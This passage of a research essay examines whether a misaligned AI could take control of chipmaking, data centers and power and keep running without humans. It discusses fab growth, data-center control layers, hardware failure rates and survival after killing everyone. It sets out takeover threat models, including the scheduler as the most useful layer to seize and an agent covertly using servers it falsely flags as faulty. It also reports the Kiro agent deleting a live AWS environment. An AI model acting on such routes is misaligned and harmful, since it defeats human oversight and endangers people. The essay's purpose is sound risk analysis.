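He is 70 to 80 percent confident in his analysis of the bottlenecks and much less confident in his assumptions about AI. He calls the 20 to 30 percent estimate "ultimately a guess", and much of the data that would improve it is secret. His experience qualifies him to judge what slows a fab down, but it helps him less in judging how fast ASML's suppliers could grow.

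Some of his reasons also support a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. A month of curing delays every new fab by a month, but it does not limit how many fabs builders can start at once. The same is true of burn-in tests and the months a wafer spends in production. Fixed times like these delay the first extra chips but limit long-run growth much less, unless each step depends on the result of the last, as it does when engineers develop a new process.

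His baseline may also be too low. Suppose fabs have 400 EUV machines at the end of 2026. If ASML delivers 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, the number in use will grow by 21 percent and then by 23 percent, which is faster than his high estimate. Wafer output may grow more slowly than the number of machines, because newer processes use more EUV exposures per wafer. Even so, ordinary investment could produce faster growth than he expects from AI.

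The supply of AI chips can also grow faster than total capacity. If AI chips used 20 percent of leading-edge wafers and foundries raised that share to 40 percent, their output would double without new machines, but makers of phones and laptops would get fewer chips. An AI that influenced how foundries allocate wafers could gain more from this in a year than from several years of faster fab construction.

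### Robots that build factories

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects much faster growth once AI can do all the cognitive work that people do. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that such an AI could also operate robots, which could then build factories, machines and more robots, so the supply of workers would no longer limit production.

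A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this matters. An economy has 100 units of equipment and produces 100 units of goods a year. People consume 80, and 15 replace worn-out equipment. The remaining 5 are new equipment, so the stock grows by 5 percent a year. If robots did all the work and people consumed nothing, 85 units would be left over, and the stock would nearly double in a year. People could not grow the stock this fast today even if they consumed nothing, because nobody would be available to operate the extra equipment.

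Binder does the calculation with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He adds the robots and computer chips that would replace human workers and uses a method from John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together. He finds that output would double about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive barely changes the result. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

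Binder expects a slower start, with total production taking several years to double at first because there are few robots and not enough machine tools to make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, or 19 percent growth a year, which is close to the engineer's high estimate for chips. The two forecasts may therefore differ less in the first two or three years than their headline numbers do.

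Beyond that, they disagree about whether AI and robots can take over the work of the companies that make the tools. The engineer mostly pictures robots replacing technicians inside fabs, while ASML and its suppliers expand at roughly their current pace. Binder assumes that robots can do the work in every industry, which would include polishing mirrors for Zeiss and assembling machines for ASML. If so, a shortage of EUV machines would be a reason to build more factories that make them.

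The input-output tables cannot settle this because they average over all of an industry's products. They can show how much chipmaking equipment the economy needs, but they do not list separately a mirror that only one company can make. If production of that mirror takes longer to expand than everything else, it limits the rest. The first phase of ASML's Eindhoven expansion will take about three years from groundbreaking to completion. To double output every year with a delay that long, ASML would have to make each round of expansion eight times as large as its existing capacity, and Zeiss would have to do the same. This is physically possible, but no company has planned on that scale. An AI could also avoid part of the problem by making older kinds of chips with DUV machines.

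Binder argues that if one task in 20 resisted automation, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This argument is much stronger for jobs that people can learn quickly. ASML reports that engineers with the skills it needs are scarce, usually can't be hired from other industries and take a long time to train. Those workers would also have unusual power over a misaligned AI, since production would stop if they walked out, however small their share of the work.

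The supply of robots is a further constraint. Binder expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years of AI becoming able to do all cognitive work. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that output currently doubles about every three years, averaged over all types of robot. A shortage of precision reducers, the gears that let a motor move a joint slowly and accurately, would cap humanoid production at roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output but far below Binder's figure. Epoch AI expects the cap to rise as suppliers respond to demand, which fits Binder's argument, but suppliers would have to build new factories first.

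Raw materials are a weaker objection because mining makes up only about 1 percent of output in Binder's model, so even much higher costs would hardly slow growth. An interview with Binder in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* makes the same point about scarcity and adds that cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy. That approach might work for warehouses and power lines, but it works badly for EUV machines, because a cheaper mirror with a rougher surface would not print the pattern.

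The engineer says he would change his mind if AI helped ASML go from making about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML plans to make about 110 in 2028.

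## Operating and repairing a data center

Finished chips no longer depend on ASML or TSMC, but they need a data center. Software handles most of a data center's operation, and AI already makes some of the decisions, but people still do nearly all of the repairs.

### Layers of control, from the grid to the chip

A data center's electricity comes from the grid or on-site turbines and passes through switchgear, which can connect or cut off each part of the building. If the supply fails, batteries take over while the backup generators start. Fixed logic controls this handover because it has to happen almost instantly. AI is more useful for planning. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) proposes an algorithm that would use weather forecasts to reserve battery energy for hot periods, and would sometimes reduce the servers' power use. The algorithm would have fewer options in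 data centers that several companies share, because the operator doesn't directly control the servers' power there. An electrician on site can open a breaker by hand, regardless of the software's commands.

Companies also rehearse power failures. Meta (2026) has introduced a test called Instantaneous PowerLoss Storm, which checks how its data centers cope with losing power without notice. Meta's older methods work well when it has at least a few hours of warning, as it usually does before a hurricane.

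A data center's building management system runs the pumps, fans and valves and raises alarms. It mostly follows simple rules, such as starting a spare pump when the pressure drops. A technician can usually switch a pump from automatic to manual at the pump's control panel.

The network connects the servers to each other and to the outside world through cables, any of which a person on site can unplug. Meta's network for training on 100,000 GPUs spans several buildings, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). Switches automatically send data around broken links, but slow links are harder to deal with. *MCCL* (2026) cites evidence that slowdowns caused by congestion last 72 minutes on average, during which one slow link can hold up a whole training job.

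Each server also contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that stays on when the server is off. Authorized staff can use it remotely to read temperatures, restart the server or replace its low-level software. An AI with access to these controllers could shut down thousands of servers at once, but it could not stop a technician from unplugging them.

The innermost layer is the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. When a chip fails, the scheduler can restart the job on another one. Meta can keep some GPUs idle as standbys, because returning all the chips to its internal cloud and requesting them again takes up to five minutes. An administrator can cancel a single job remotely, but a technician at the rack usually can't tell whose job is running and can only switch the machine off.

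The scheduler is the most valuable layer to an AI seeking compute because it determines which jobs the chips run. Controlling the power or cooling would let the AI damage the chips, or threaten to, but not use them.

### From advice to direct control of cooling

Data-center operators began handing cooling decisions to AI around 2016, when Google and its AI lab DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centers. Operators checked the recommendations and carried them out themselves, but they found this took too much effort and asked whether they could get similar energy savings without doing it by hand. By 2018 the AI was setting the cooling directly, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018).

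Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use. The system discarded settings whose predictions were too uncertain, chose those predicted to use the least energy within its safety limits, and sent them to the data center. A local control system checked them against separate limits before applying them. Operators could end AI control at any time, which returned the plant to its ordinary rules.

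Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency over the plant's record before AI control rose from 12 percent to around 30 percent. Some of the AI's methods surprised the operators, such as using winter weather to make the water colder than normal. DeepMind gave up some possible savings by confining the system to a narrow range of settings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

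These were strong safeguards, and the operators kept the power to override the AI. But they stopped checking each decision because it was tedious, and nobody had to persuade them to stop. The same could easily happen in other layers, including ones with weaker safeguards.

Google's approach has spread, though not everywhere. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, reports that very large data centers later used comparable methods to tune cooling and detect unreasonable operating conditions. Experiments with reinforcement learning cut cooling costs by a little over 10 percent compared with manual settings. Yet *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) still describes PID control, a much older method, as the industry standard. A PID controller reacts to a temperature error according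 to its size, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing, but can't anticipate the heat a new job is about to produce. Reinforcement learning could anticipate that heat, but it often has to try unsafe settings to learn, and it lacks the guarantees a critical cooling plant requires.

Better cooling control would also tend to connect cooling with job scheduling, which is now separate. The heat in an AI data center depends on which jobs are running, so a cooling controller works better if it has access to the job schedule, and better still if it can delay jobs when the cooling is near its limit. An AI given that power for good engineering reasons would control both the cooling and the use of the chips.

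### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let an AI coding agent called Kiro change a live system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised by The Standard. The company's AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator, and AWS did not yet require a second person to review such changes, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

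Amazon disputes much of this. It blames user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls", and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also calls the Financial Times's report of a second outage involving AI tools "entirely false". The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

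The two accounts of the December outage are easier to reconcile than Amazon's tone suggests. The access settings allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and Kiro chose to do it. A human engineer with the same permissions could have done so too, but many would have hesitated. Ordinary automation can also do more damage than an AI agent. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon blamed a larger AWS outage in October 2025 on a bug in its automation software.

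Nothing suggests that Kiro had a hostile goal. Its permissions gave it operational control of a small part of AWS, and it used that control badly. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at one level while keeping it at a higher one. In this case, Amazon lost control of a billing tool for some hours but kept control of its cloud and could change the rules afterwards. A misaligned agent with the same permissions would not need to hack anything either, and it could do something less conspicuous than deleting a service.

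Mandatory review would make that harder, as long as the reviewers keep reading what they approve. Google's cooling operators found vetting one system's recommendations burdensome, and AWS engineers may have to review far more changes as agents write more of the code.

### How often the hardware fails

Large AI systems break down often. Meta's 2024 training run for its language model Llama 3 used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Hardware caused 78 percent of them. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every 30 minutes.

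Newer figures are of the same order. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. They also report that a job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs to a server, that rate would mean one interruption every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. *MCCL* covers only network links and assumes that each lasts five years on average.

| Basis of the estimate | Minutes between failures at 100,000 GPUs |
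|---|---|
| Llama 3 run in 2024, scaled up | 30 |
| Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs, scaled up | 50 |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 18 |
| Network links alone | 26 |

The gap between 18 and 50 minutes is large for two figures from one company. Bigger jobs depend on more switches and cables between buildings, which may explain part of the difference.

One failed GPU can stop a whole training job, because the GPUs normally work in step. The job then has to restart from its last saved state. At 100,000 GPUs, a restart took Meta up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, only 8 minutes of each 18 would be useful, or 44 percent. Salpekar and colleagues therefore divided the GPUs into groups that can each train for a while without the others. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, which cuts the delay to 3 minutes and raises the useful share to 80 percent. An AI that only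 wanted to keep running would have an easier time, because answering queries or operating as an agent takes far fewer chips working in step than training does.

An interruption also doesn't always mean that something is broken. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. Failure rates depend heavily on what people count as a failure. Another ByteDance system recorded 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, more than 90 times the Llama 3 rate per chip, and still spent 97 percent of its time on useful training.

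Software handles most of these events. In one deployment described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures without human help. In many such cases, though, "resolved" means that the job kept running, perhaps on other machines. A server with a broken part still has to wait for someone to fix it.

IBM's experience with its own AI clusters is a better guide to the repair work. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in those clusters, and many of these failures required vendor repair. If the rate applies to whole servers, a site with 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers would have 250 to 625 hardware failures a month, or roughly 8 to 21 a day.

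### Diagnosis by AI, repair by hand

Google now uses AI to tell its technicians what to fix. An AI server contains over 100 replaceable parts, and a fault in one often causes symptoms in another. If several GPUs report the same problem, for instance, the cause may be a component they share. Google's earlier system relied on hundreds of hand-written rules, which engineers had to extend for every new type of machine.

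Its replacement, HardwareDx, is a neural network that works on a map of how the parts connect. After monitoring software takes a faulty machine offline, stress tests run on it for many hours. HardwareDx uses the results to estimate which parts are faulty, and the technician follows a repair plan for each type of part. If the central processor seems faulty, the technician first removes and reconnects it, then replaces it if that doesn't help, and finally replaces the motherboard. The machine goes back to testing after each attempt. If too many attempts fail, the case goes to an expert technician.

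In *HardwareDx*, Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026) compared the system with the old rules on live machines. With HardwareDx, the share of cases with an automated diagnosis rose from 83.1 to 93.9 percent on servers with Nvidia's H100 chips, and from 72.9 to 82.8 percent on a new type of server with Google's own chips. Average repair time fell by 18.3 and 16.1 percent, respectively. The H100 trial was small, and its standard error allows for a reduction of anywhere from about 3 to 33 percent. The improvement on Google's own chips is much more certain.

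People still have to handle the hard faults. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, 37 interruptions came from invalid numbers or from silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. Engineers traced them to seven servers in investigations that took several hours to several days. In one case, the only sign was that 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters had suddenly become enormous. The investigations were mostly digital work, so newer AI agents might do them well.

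HardwareDx is also relevant to Cotra and Lee's dispute about unwritten know-how. The system learns from records of past repairs and from experts' judgments about which part was at fault, and it applies some of that knowledge to new machines. When H200 servers became generally available, it identified the correct repair in 72 percent of cases. Four months later, with more data, it did so in 94 percent. An AI can therefore learn much of what data-center experts know about diagnosis, but it still needs examples from people when the hardware changes.

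Technicians at these sites already take many of their instructions from software, so an AI that replaced HardwareDx would have a good deal of operational control without any robots. HardwareDx only predicts faults and cannot plan, but a general-purpose agent in its place could declare healthy servers faulty and use them for its own work during the many hours set aside for testing. Stress tests also use a lot of power, so electricity use might not reveal this. The agent could do this only on a small scale, because Google tracks how long repairs take and would notice if many servers failed to return to service.

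### Robots at Meta

In August 2026 WIRED reported that Meta was testing robots for maintenance work in its data centers, based on interviews with current and former workers. The tasks include swapping network cables, restarting servers, cutting power to equipment and reseating components, which means taking them out and plugging them back in. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarises the trials:

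- At Altoona, Iowa, Meta has tested two robots from Watney Robotics, each with two arms, on cabling since June 2025.
- At the Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, machines from ABB reseat components.
- Meta is also testing an arm made by Kinova for switching servers off and on.

The robots work under human supervision and are slower than technicians. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the dense cabling that Nvidia's GB300 systems require, so the newest AI hardware is the hardest for them to service. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that there had been many pilots and demonstrations "but no provable working solution".

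Simpler robots that move server racks and track inventory already operate at several Meta sites, but they too depend on people. The inventory robot's camera can't distinguish a green indicator light from a red one. tbreak adds that the robots have trouble with cables on the floor and need people to open doors for them or guide them between buildings. Engineers can easily solve the problems with coloured lights and closed doors, so those limits may not last long, but dense cabling is a more serious obstacle.

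One Meta worker estimated that if trials of a cable-swapping robot succeed, it could take over up to 80 percent of the workload in some roles. Meta itself has made no such forecast and has announced no timetable. The remaining 20 percent could include repairs that a site needs to keep running. Meanwhile, Meta runs training programmes meant to produce thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year.

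Other companies are working on similar machines. Microsoft has built a laboratory system in which one robot arm moves cables aside while a second plugs an optical transceiver into the port behind them. The transceiver connects a fibre cable to a server or switch. *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026) reports that robot dogs at that price guard some of the largest data centers in the United States. Patrolling a site doesn't require the ability to make repairs, such as replacing a failed pump.

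### How many people a site needs

AI data centers employ few people for their size and cost. An analysis by Data Centre Geeks, reported in Information Age, found that they typically have 15 to 300 workers and that a large, efficient site creates one lasting job per US$33 million invested. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will cost about US$50 billion and should provide 1,000 permanent jobs, about a third fewer than that ratio implies. A site planned in Queensland, with Anthropic as its main tenant, should have 1,400 direct operational jobs, twice as many as the ratio implies. Both job figures are projections for unfinished sites, and developers who want local support have a reason to overstate them.

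A data center has far fewer people on site at any one time than it employs. A week has 168 hours, so someone who works 40 hours covers less than a quarter of it. Even if all 1,000 of Hyperion's permanent staff worked in shifts on site, only about 240 would be there at once. Contractors and the vendors who repair failed hardware add to this number.

Robots could reduce the staff further, but the last jobs they take over may have little to do with computers. The economist Julie Toth told Information Age that some human supervision would always be necessary, because sites hold hazards such as diesel for the backup generators. That prediction may not hold, given how quickly robots are improving, but for now fuel deliveries, leaks and fires all require people.

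### If the staff left

If everyone left a site with 100,000 GPUs while the software and the power grid kept running, very little would change at first. Servers would fail every day, and the scheduler would move their jobs to working ones. At IBM's failure rates, between 86 and 94 percent of the servers would still be working after three months without repairs.

Spare machines would make up for even this loss for a while. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on the Delta system and projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to absorb GPU failures. At a loss of 2 to 5 percent a month, an unstaffed site would use up a 5 percent reserve in one to two and a half months and a 20 percent reserve in about four to eleven months.

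Individual servers would therefore fail first, but the site as a whole would probably stop because of a power or cooling fault. Those systems serve many racks at once, and a cooling failure leaves very little time for repairs. If a rack producing 100 kilowatts of heat were cooled by a loop holding 100 litres of water, and the loop could not release the heat, the water would warm by one degree Celsius about every four seconds and by 20 degrees in under a minute and a half. The chips would slow down and then switch themselves off to avoid damage.

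Data centers have spare pumps in case one fails, and cooling caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues counted. But that record comes from a site where people cleaned filters, treated the water and repaired the first pump before the second one failed. Without people, each fault would use up a backup that nobody replaced. A leak could be worse, because someone has to find it, close off the pipe and refill the loop.

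Power could fail sooner or much later, depending on the grid. As long as the grid held, the generators would hardly matter. If the grid failed, a site with enough diesel for 48 hours would run for that long unless the power came back or somebody delivered more fuel. A generator that did not start would shorten this time. A site that makes its own power with gas turbines would avoid some of the grid's problems, but it would need gas from a pipeline and mechanics for the turbines.

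A reasonable guess is that a well-built data center with no staff and a steady grid would run for several weeks to a few months before a cooling or electrical fault shut down a large part of it. In a long grid failure, it would last only days. The guess is rough because the failure rates come from staffed sites, and a single leak could shut down a data hall in the first week.

An AI that ran the site could probably do better than these figures suggest. It could switch off most of the racks at once to reduce the load on the pumps and make the fuel last longer, and keep the idle servers as spares. If it needed only a tenth of the chips, it could lose most of the building and keep running, as long as power and cooling still reached the part it used. Idle chips wear out more slowly than busy ones, so many might still work years later if a person or robot repaired the cooling.

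## How long existing chips and power would last without people

An unstaffed data center that stopped after a few months would be of little use to an AI with long-term goals. But an AI with robots could move parts between the world's many data centers, and it might then run on existing hardware for years without a fab. How long it could do this matters to a long-running argument about whether a misaligned AI could kill everyone and still keep itself running.

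### Would killing everyone be suicide?

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replies that both sides can lose a conflict, because an AI that killed all humans would destroy the system that sustains it. People run the power plants, replace broken parts and manufacture the replacements. AI Impacts estimates that GPUs last about five to seven years, and nobody would be left to make new ones.

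AI Impacts argues that an AI that taught itself to do all these jobs could not be sure of its skills without practising them, and that people would notice it making chips or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could instead persuade or enslave the workers until it had learned from them, but it would need the cooperation of people all over the world, which is harder to get than that of a small group it has picked. An AI without long-term goals might not care about its own survival, but it would also have less reason to seize power.

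These answers show that killing everyone would be a gamble for the AI, not that it would lose. It would not need to know how to make chips on the first day. It would only need to be confident of learning before the old ones ran out, and it would weigh that risk against the risk of waiting, since people might shut it down or build a rival. A comment under *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, the same essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that an AI with enough automated industry might have years to learn how to repair and expand it. ("TAI" stands for transformative AI.)

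Another comment there describes how a less capable AI could doom itself by mistake. It seizes data centers and power without thinking ahead, wrecks human society, and later needs maintenance that nobody is left to do.

### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses a thought experiment to challenge the idea that an AI needs human industry to survive. In it, everyone dies at once, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. Every chip and panel the robots scavenge can support another copy of the AI. If one robot breaks, the other repairs it, and together they can build crude new robots from scrap.

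Byrnes says that solar cells can work for 30 years, and that an AI that could not replace its chips would carefully keep them cool and free of dust. He expects it to find usable GPUs in ordinary houses and hundreds of millions more in data centers. The data-center figure is probably far too high, since the largest designers had shipped only about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, but his argument doesn't need that many. Learning to make chips would take the AI a long time, but it would face no time pressure from people.

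A critic replied that the robots, panels and chips all depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. The critic expected power to fail first, with the grid collapsing within days and the AI having no electricity after two weeks at most. Byrnes answered that he had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need a grid. The critic, who had missed this, agreed that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild the supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

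The critic and Byrnes were therefore partly talking about different AIs. The critic's two-week deadline applies to an AI that fills large data centers and draws power from the grid, while Byrnes had in mind one small enough to run on salvaged solar panels. They still disagreed about whether a dangerous AI could be that small. Neither gave figures for how often the robots would break.

### How fast the chips would fail

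If a share f of the working chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is

(1 - f)^t

At 9 percent a year, 62 percent of the chips would be left after five years and 39 percent after ten.

The 9 percent figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, which uses data from Meta's Llama 3 training run. In 54 days, the run's 16,384 GPUs had 220 faults in the processors or their memory. That is 1.3 percent of the number of GPUs, or 9 percent over a year. These faults interrupted the training job but did not necessarily destroy a chip. *Leto* gives the example of a memory error that ends the program using that memory but leaves the GPU able to run a new one without a reset.

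Other sources give very different rates:

| Basis for the failure rate | Failing each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan supercomputer, best-cooled GPUs | 1.7% | 92% | 84% |
| Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs, GPU faults | 3.3% | 85% | 71% |
| Llama 3 run, GPU and memory faults | 9% | 62% | 39% |
| Epoch AI's failure rate for the H100 | 16% | 42% | 17% |
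| *GATE*'s reading of the Titan data | 30% | 17% | 3% |

The 16 percent figure is probably too high. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates that an H100 fails about once every 50,000 hours, but that matches the rate at which the Llama 3 training run stopped for any unexpected reason, including software bugs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes only 58.7 percent of those stops to GPU problems.

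The 3.3 percent figure is based on a count by Salpekar and colleagues, in which GPUs and their memory caused 214 of 678 interruptions, and on an assumption of eight GPUs per server. Part of the improvement since Llama 3 came from quickly taking malfunctioning GPUs out of service, which helps a training job but leaves fewer chips in use.

Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, provides the best long-term data, because today's AI data centers are too young. It ran 18,688 GPUs from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study of Titan for an average GPU life of 2.8 years, and assumes that about 30 percent of GPUs fail each year. At that rate, more than 90 percent would have failed within seven years. But *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) analyses Titan data with 4,220 first failures among 19,319 GPUs over nearly seven years,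 or 22 percent. Some of those GPUs were in the machine for only part of that time, so the true failure rate is higher than this figure suggests, but it is unlikely to be as high as 30 percent a year. The 2.8-year average probably leaves out most of the GPUs that never failed.

Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* looks at the GPUs in the bottom cages of Titan's cabinets, where the cold air came in. More than 95 percent of them survived three years. After six years, more than 90 percent of those in the coolest positions still worked, compared with more than 60 percent of those at the top of the same cages. Good cooling could therefore matter more to an AI than which model of chip it salvaged.

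Titan also shows why assuming a constant failure rate can be misleading. Its GPUs began to fail in 2016 because a resistor on their circuit boards was corroding, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. Heat and heavy use made failure more likely, so an AI that kept its chips cool and used them lightly might have lost fewer. But the flaw took about four years to appear, and every board of that design had the same resistor. An AI running on millions of nearly identical Nvidia boards could lose many of them in a short time to an undiscovered flaw.

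Newer chips may also be less durable. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s, possibly because they have more memory. These chips can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one, but *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* notes that this fails once that part of the memory has no spares left. Staff on the Delta system replace GPUs that keep reporting this problem.

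Failures elsewhere in a server are more common. At 2 percent a month, the lowest of the IBM rates in *ReviveMoE*, only 30 percent of servers would be left after five years if each failure disabled a server for good, though many GPUs in the failed servers would still work. If 3.3 percent of GPUs failed each year, 85 percent would still work after five years, but only 26 percent of eight-GPU servers would have all eight working. An AI with robots could move working GPUs out of failed or incomplete servers to fill the gaps in others. Without robots, it could use only the GPUs left in each working server.

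### Retired chips are not dead chips

Companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more work per watt. In Goedecke's example, Nvidia's B100 supposedly draws twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work. He says Oak Ridge shut down its Titan supercomputer for the same reason.

He also says the popular claim that GPUs last three years at most comes from an anonymous Google architect, quoted by an anonymous investor, apparently from an interview with a firm that pays insiders for confident answers. Better evidence suggests that GPUs last longer. The cloud company CoreWeave has rented out A100s into 2029, nine years after the model's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Google has said that it still runs eight-year-old AI chips at full utilization.

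Investors also debate how long GPUs last, but they mostly mean how long the chips will earn money. Fortune (2025) reports an estimate that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Even if the estimate is right, it would hardly matter to an AI without competitors.

Analysts quoted by Fortune think better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. An AI that doubled the work it got from each chip would make up for more than seven years of failures at 9 percent a year. It could repeat such a doubling only a limited number of times, and companies may already have made the easiest improvements before the AI took over.

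### Where the electricity would come from

A grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment. If everyone died, faults would disconnect lines and power plants, and nobody would reconnect them. The critic's estimate of a collapse within days is plausible for the grid as a whole, though the exchange contains little evidence for it. An AI with operational control of the grid might power its data centers for longer by cutting off homes and factories and keeping a few plants connected to the data centers.

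An AI running power plants without people would have to ration fuel. Halving a plant's output roughly doubles how long its fuel lasts. If a coal plant had enough coal for 60 days at full output and couldn't run steadily below 40 percent of its capacity, the coal would last at most 150 days, provided that machines could still move it from the pile to the boiler. Most gas plants store little fuel and would stop soon after the pipelines lost pressure. A nuclear reactor can typically run for 18 to 24 months before refuelling, but it is designed to shut down after many kinds of fault, including some on the grid, and people restart it. Hydroelectric dams might last longest because rain refills their reservoirs, but they would stop when debris blocked an intake or a bearing wore out.

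Solar panels need no fuel, so their output would decline gradually, more like the stock of working chips. A panel that loses 0.5 percent of its output each year still produces 86 percent of its original output after 30 years. The inverters and batteries wear out sooner. If each chip had its own power equipment, and 10 percent of the equipment and 9 percent of the chips failed each year, both would still work in only 37 percent of the pairs after five years. Robots that could connect working chips to working equipment would raise this to 59 percent.

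Byrnes's figure of one solar panel per chip is too low for continuous use. Tom's Hardware puts the maximum power of an air-cooled server with eight A100s at 6.5 kilowatts, or 156 kilowatt-hours a day. A 400-watt panel that gets the equivalent of five hours of full sun produces 2 kilowatt-hours a day, so the server would need about 78 panels, or ten per GPU. To run through a 14-hour night, it would also need 91 kilowatt-hours of storage, about the capacity of two smaller electric-car batteries. A current Nvidia rack, which draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, would need around 1,500 panels and a working liquid-cooling system.

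The AI could avoid the batteries by saving its state each evening and resuming in the morning. One panel could run an A100 for about two and a half hours a day, which would be slow but enough for the AI to survive if nothing urgent happened at night. Its robots could not repair anything while it was off unless they had their own controllers.

Byrnes notes that many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, so someone would also have to rewire them. He thinks a resourceful electrical engineer could do this with car batteries and common parts, so an AI as clever as von Neumann could too. The AI probably could work out the wiring, but robots would have to do it.

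### How many robots and how many chips

The durability of the robots may decide the matter more than that of the chips. Suppose two robots each break down at random every m days on average, and the working one takes r days on average to repair the other. If both are broken at once, nothing can repair them. The average time until that happens is

T = m²/(2r) + 3m/2

With repairs that take one day, the results are:

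| Average time between breakdowns | Average time until both robots are broken |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 35 days |
| 30 days | 1.4 years |
| 1 year | 184 years |

If the robots broke down weekly, the critic's "weeks or months" would be about right, while robots that broke down yearly would outlast the solar panels. Adding a third robot would extend the 35 days to only about 103. All these times assume that a robot can make any repair and always has the parts, but current robots are still poor at putting things back together.

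Robot parts could run out well before the chips do. In a discussion with Cotra, Lee gives the example of a robot that works for only a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. Two such robots would need 104 motors a year, which they could get by stripping 52 other humanoids of the same model. Cotra believes manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, so two robots might find enough motors for decades if they could reach the other humanoids. A thousand robots would need 52,000 motors a year and would soon run out unless they learned to make motors or build a better elbow.

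The number of robots an AI needs depends on what it is trying to keep running. Lee and Cotra are discussing a whole industrial society, with mines and fabs, which Cotra thinks would take millions of humanoid bodies to run. Lee says that if a thousand were enough, an AI could get by with robots that broke down every week by repairing or replacing them. Byrnes starts with two robots because his AI only has to last until it has built more.

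If 20 million AI chips failed at a constant 9 percent a year, 10 million would be left after about 7 years, 200,000 after 49 years and 20,000 after 73. At 30 percent a year, the number would fall to 20,000 in 19 years. Those 20,000 chips could run 20,000 copies of the AI if each copy fitted on one chip, but only two if each copy needed 10,000 chips. Each of those two copies would need about 100,000 solar panels to run day and night. The failure rate is unlikely to stay constant for that long, but an AI might slow the losses by using only a few of its chips at a time and keeping the rest cool and dry.

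To survive indefinitely, the AI would eventually have to make chips. Byrnes thinks it could use electron-beam lithography, which draws patterns with a beam of electrons, instead of EUV machines. Electron-beam machines are much simpler but so slow that matching a modern fab would take warehouses full of them. Human companies would find that too expensive, but an AI with no competitors might do it. The critic guessed that AIs left with little compute and few easily accessible resources would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. If 9 percent of the remaining chips failed each year, the last of the 20 million would fail after about 180 years.

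## Controlling the supply chain through people and companies

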